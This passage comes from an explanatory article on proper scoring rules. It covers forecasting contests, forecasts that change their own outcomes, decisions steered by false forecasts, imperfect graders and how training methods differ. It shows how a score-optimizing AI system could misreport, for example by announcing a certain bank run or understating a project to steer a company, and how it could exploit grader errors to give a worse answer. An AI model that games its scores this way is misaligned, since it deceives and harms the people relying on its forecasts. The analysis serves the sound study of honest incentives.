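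Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more such events, reporting 70% still beats any set of reports close to 90%, provided the rivals are roughly honest. The gain is very small, because an honest forecaster would beat a single rival 99.9% of the time anyway. This gives a human forecaster little reason to misreport, but it means honesty is not the best strategy even in a long contest. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and are unsure enough about the events and each other's forecasts. Adding events can break this condition, because the better forecaster pulls ahead.

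Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best. Their remedy is another lottery. With n forecasters, each has a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 − (q − x)². If the event happens in the earlier example, honest forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 score 0.96 and 0.99, so the chances of winning are 48.5% and 51.5%. Honesty is now best, but the prize goes to the better forecaster only slightly more often than under a coin toss.

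A second version runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins most of them. If the events are independent, the best forecaster almost certainly wins in the end, but this can take a very large number of events. Suppose the true probabilities are all 0.7, one forecaster always says 0.7, and the other always says 0.8. In the previous section, the honest forecaster's average lead reached twice its standard error after about 340 events. With lotteries, this takes about 40,000 events.

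*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes a faster method, based on an online learning algorithm. It needs on the order of log(n)/ε² events to find a forecaster within ε of the best among n, the same order as when no forecaster is strategic.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. But published forecasts often can influence it, and researchers call such forecasts performative. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers onto other roads.

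Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2 + 0.4q once people have seen the forecast q. Only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after publication. Solving q = 0.2 + 0.4q gives q = 1/3. But the expected Brier score is

(0.2 + 0.4q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.4q)q² = 0.2 + 0.2q²

which is lowest at q = 0. The forecaster does best by saying 0%, although the event then has a probability of 20%.

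| Forecast | Resulting probability | Regret | p(1 − p) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.200 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The false forecast adds a regret of 0.04 to the expected loss, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which subtracts 0.062. Log loss also rewards a false forecast here, although it makes a forecast of 0% far too risky. The best report under log loss is about 18%, which gives the event a probability of about 27%.

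Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases where forecasts influence events, even when only one forecast is self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about this influence, an intermediate self-consistent forecast almost never has the best expected score.

Under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. The example reaches this limit, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influences, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Because the influences were random, this average is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

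Their example of a bank run shows that the incentive can also be dangerous. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast q that customers will rush to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

Under this formula, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, but the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 100%. That forecast leads to a run with probability 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.054, while the best low forecast, about 3%, scores 0.078. A system that optimized only its score would therefore announce that a bank run was certain.

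Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, if there is a known limit on the influence, a proper rule can bring the best report as close as desired to a self-consistent one. The rule's weight function grows exponentially, and to keep the error at 0.01 when the influence is 0.4, it has to grow like e^(40q). In the first example, the best report under this rule is 35% and the resulting probability is 34%. But the rule has almost 800 times as much weight at 2/3 as at 1/2, so a model trained on it might learn very little about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

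Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the score that rewards predictability. The penalty is then the noise-corrected squared gap from the section on binning, calculated from several independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. On average it equals the squared difference between the forecast and the resulting probability, so it is lowest for a self-consistent forecast. The method needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, so it can't be used for a single election. It also gives the same average penalty to all three self-consistent forecasts of a bank run, even though one of them makes a run much less likely than the others do.

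Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models both audits and forecasts that influence the outcome, and gives a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

### Forecasts that nobody scores

When a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision, we can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. Boeken and colleagues use the example of an epidemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large wave is above 50%, distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. No single forecast can be correct, because a forecast above 50% prevents the wave and any other forecast allows it. But a forecaster can correctly say 0% with distancing and 100% without it.

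Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a company chooses between two projects by picking the one with the higher forecast probability of success. Project X succeeds with probability 0.5 and project Y with probability 0.25. Only the forecast for the chosen project will be scored, so the forecaster may be able to influence which forecast that is.

If the forecaster is honest, the company picks X, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for X and 25% for Y, the company picks Y, and the expected score is 0.1875. The forecast for Y is exactly right, and nobody tests the false forecast for X. Lying about X improves the forecaster's expected score but halves the company's chance of success.

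One remedy is to give the forecaster a share in the company's success, plus a small amount of an ordinary proper score. Suppose the forecaster earns 1 if the project succeeds, plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). An honest forecaster then earns 0.65 on average, while one who steers the company to Y earns about 0.41. The added score must be smaller than the difference between the projects' chances of success, so the company needs to know roughly how large that difference is. The forecast for the rejected project can still be wrong, as long as it is too low to change the decision.

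Another remedy is to choose partly at random. Suppose the company picks the recommended project 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, then divides the Brier score by the probability of the choice it made. The expected score is then the sum of the expected scores for both projects, which is 0.4375 for honest forecasts and 0.5275 for the false ones. Lower scores are better, so this rewards honesty. But the company sometimes knowingly takes the worse project, which lowers its chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. The scores are also noisier, because those for the less likely choice are multiplied by ten.

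Some questions never resolve, for instance because nobody can find out what happened. If this is equally likely whatever the forecast and the outcome, leaving those questions out doesn't distort the scoring of the others. If every yes is discovered but only 60% of the noes are, leaving out the unresolved questions has the same effect as weighting questions by outcome, and the best report for an event with a 30% chance is 42%.

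A forecaster who knows in advance that a question won't resolve has no reason to answer it honestly. When finding the answers is possible but expensive, an auditor can preserve the incentive for honesty by checking a random sample of questions after all the forecasts are in. Honesty is still optimal if the auditor checks one question in ten, but the standard error of the average score is about three times as large as it would be if the auditor checked every question.

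### Graders that make mistakes

A score depends on the outcome that the grader records, which may be wrong. Suppose a grader flips 10% of all labels at random. An event with a true probability of 95% gets a yes with probability

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

so the best report is 86% under any strictly proper rule. In general it is 0.1 + 0.8p, and even a certain event deserves only 90%. The scoring rule still rewards an honest forecast, but of the grader's verdict instead of the event. With enough training data, a model will learn to predict that verdict.

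An audit that uses the same grader can't detect the problem, because a model that outputs 86% will look perfectly calibrated and one that correctly outputs 95% will look overconfident by nine points. Errors in an answer key, like those found in Humanity's Last Exam, have the same effect.

If the error rate is known and the same for all questions, one can convert the reports back with (q − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or correct the score itself:

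(0.9 × score for the recorded outcome − 0.1 × score for the opposite outcome) ÷ 0.8

On average, the corrected score equals the score a perfect grader would have given. But somebody has to check a sample of labels carefully to estimate the error rate, and the correction makes scores noisier.

Grading errors are often systematic. If a grader records a no whenever it finds no evidence of an event, and it finds evidence for only 60% of the events that happen, a proper scoring rule rewards a forecast of 30% for an event with a probability of 50%. A general correction for random flips would not fix this.

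The problem is worse when the model chooses the answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan and colleagues) assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers and that the evaluator identifies them. Suppose the model can give answer A, which is right with probability 0.7, or answer B, which is right with probability 0.6. The grader makes random errors on A 10% of the time, so it accepts A with probability 0.66. It always accepts B when B is right and accepts B 40% of the time when B is wrong, so it accepts B with probability 0.76.

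Under the combined reward for correctness and calibration, an answer's average reward is the square of its chance of acceptance, which is 0.44 for A and 0.58 for B. The model therefore does best by giving B, the worse answer, with 76% confidence. Correcting the confidence afterwards would not change the answer to A.

### What counts as a language model's belief

A report is normally called honest if it matches what the forecaster believes. Oesterheld and colleagues say they assume an AI model has explicit beliefs that its reports can agree or disagree with. It is not obvious what these beliefs would be for a language model.

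Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 when it picks its answer, then writes that it is 90% confident in A. Answers it gives this way to similar questions are right 75% of the time. The mismatch between 60% and 90% does not necessarily make the written statement dishonest, because the 60% may not be the model's belief that A is correct. The model may assign probability to A for unrelated reasons, such as how often similar phrases appear in its training data. The token probabilities can also be badly calibrated, as they were in Damani and colleagues' experiment.

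When two numbers could each count as the model's belief, a proper score does not determine which one does. Training on the score favours a report of 75%, which matches neither. The resulting confidence is more accurate, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the answer. But a good score is not evidence that the model is reporting an inner state, since a separate program that predicted the model's errors could get the same score.

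The probability p can mean two different things. For a human expert, p is a belief, and propriety means that the expert has no reason to misstate it. In training, p is the frequency of an outcome in the data, and propriety means that predicting this frequency gives the lowest average loss. Haghtalab and colleagues use a definition of truthfulness that also refers to actual probabilities rather than beliefs.

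### Seeking a score and following a gradient

The failures above describe what a forecaster would do to get the best score. A network in training need not behave this way, because its parameters change in a direction that depends on the training algorithm as well as the scores.

Take the event with probability 0.2 + 0.4q. In ordinary supervised training, the program treats each outcome as fixed and calculates how the Brier score would change if only the forecast moved. The average slope is

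2(q − (0.2 + 0.4q)) = 1.2q − 0.4

which is zero at the self-consistent forecast of 1/3. The program ignores the fact that a lower forecast would also have changed the outcome. Retraining from scratch on the outcomes of the previous forecast has the same effect. A model that starts at 50% moves to 40%, then 36%, then 34.4%, and approaches 1/3.

A policy gradient method such as GRPO instead makes better-scoring forecasts more frequent. If each forecast influences its own outcome, the scores include that influence, and training moves the forecasts towards 0%. Oesterheld and colleagues draw this distinction in general terms. Supervised updates tend towards self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, while policy gradients optimize the score, including the forecast's influence on the outcome.

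Language models that write their confidence as text usually learn by the second kind of method. But this matters only if the forecast affects the outcome during training. Turtel and colleagues trained on news events that had already happened, so no response could change them.

GRPO's comparison of responses within a group offers some further protection. Suppose a developer publishes one forecast from each group and scores the whole group against the outcome that follows. If the forecasts are close together, the published one changes all their scores by nearly the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes most of this effect. Without the division by the standard deviation, training would then tend towards the self-consistent forecast after all. This protection would disappear if the developer published each response to a different audience and scored it on that audience's behaviour.

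A self-consistent forecast is accurate but may still do harm. In the bank-run example, repeated retraining moves the forecast to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on the first forecast, and the score has no effect on which of the two results occurs.

Oesterheld and colleagues also caution that the direction of the gradient isn't the only influence on the final model. A developer who tries many training set-ups and keeps the one with the best total score may select a model that exploits its influence on events, even if each set-up uses supervised updates. In new situations, a trained model may also pursue a different objective from the one that training rewarded.

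An error can also persist when nothing rewards it. Suppose a network starts with an incorrect forecast of 20% for project X and a forecast of 25% for project Y. The company always picks Y, so the training data never contain an outcome for X, and no update corrects the 20%. A strategic forecaster would have produced the same two numbers on purpose. Occasionally trying X at random solves the problem in both cases, because the strategic forecaster then loses points for the false forecast and the network gets data to learn from.
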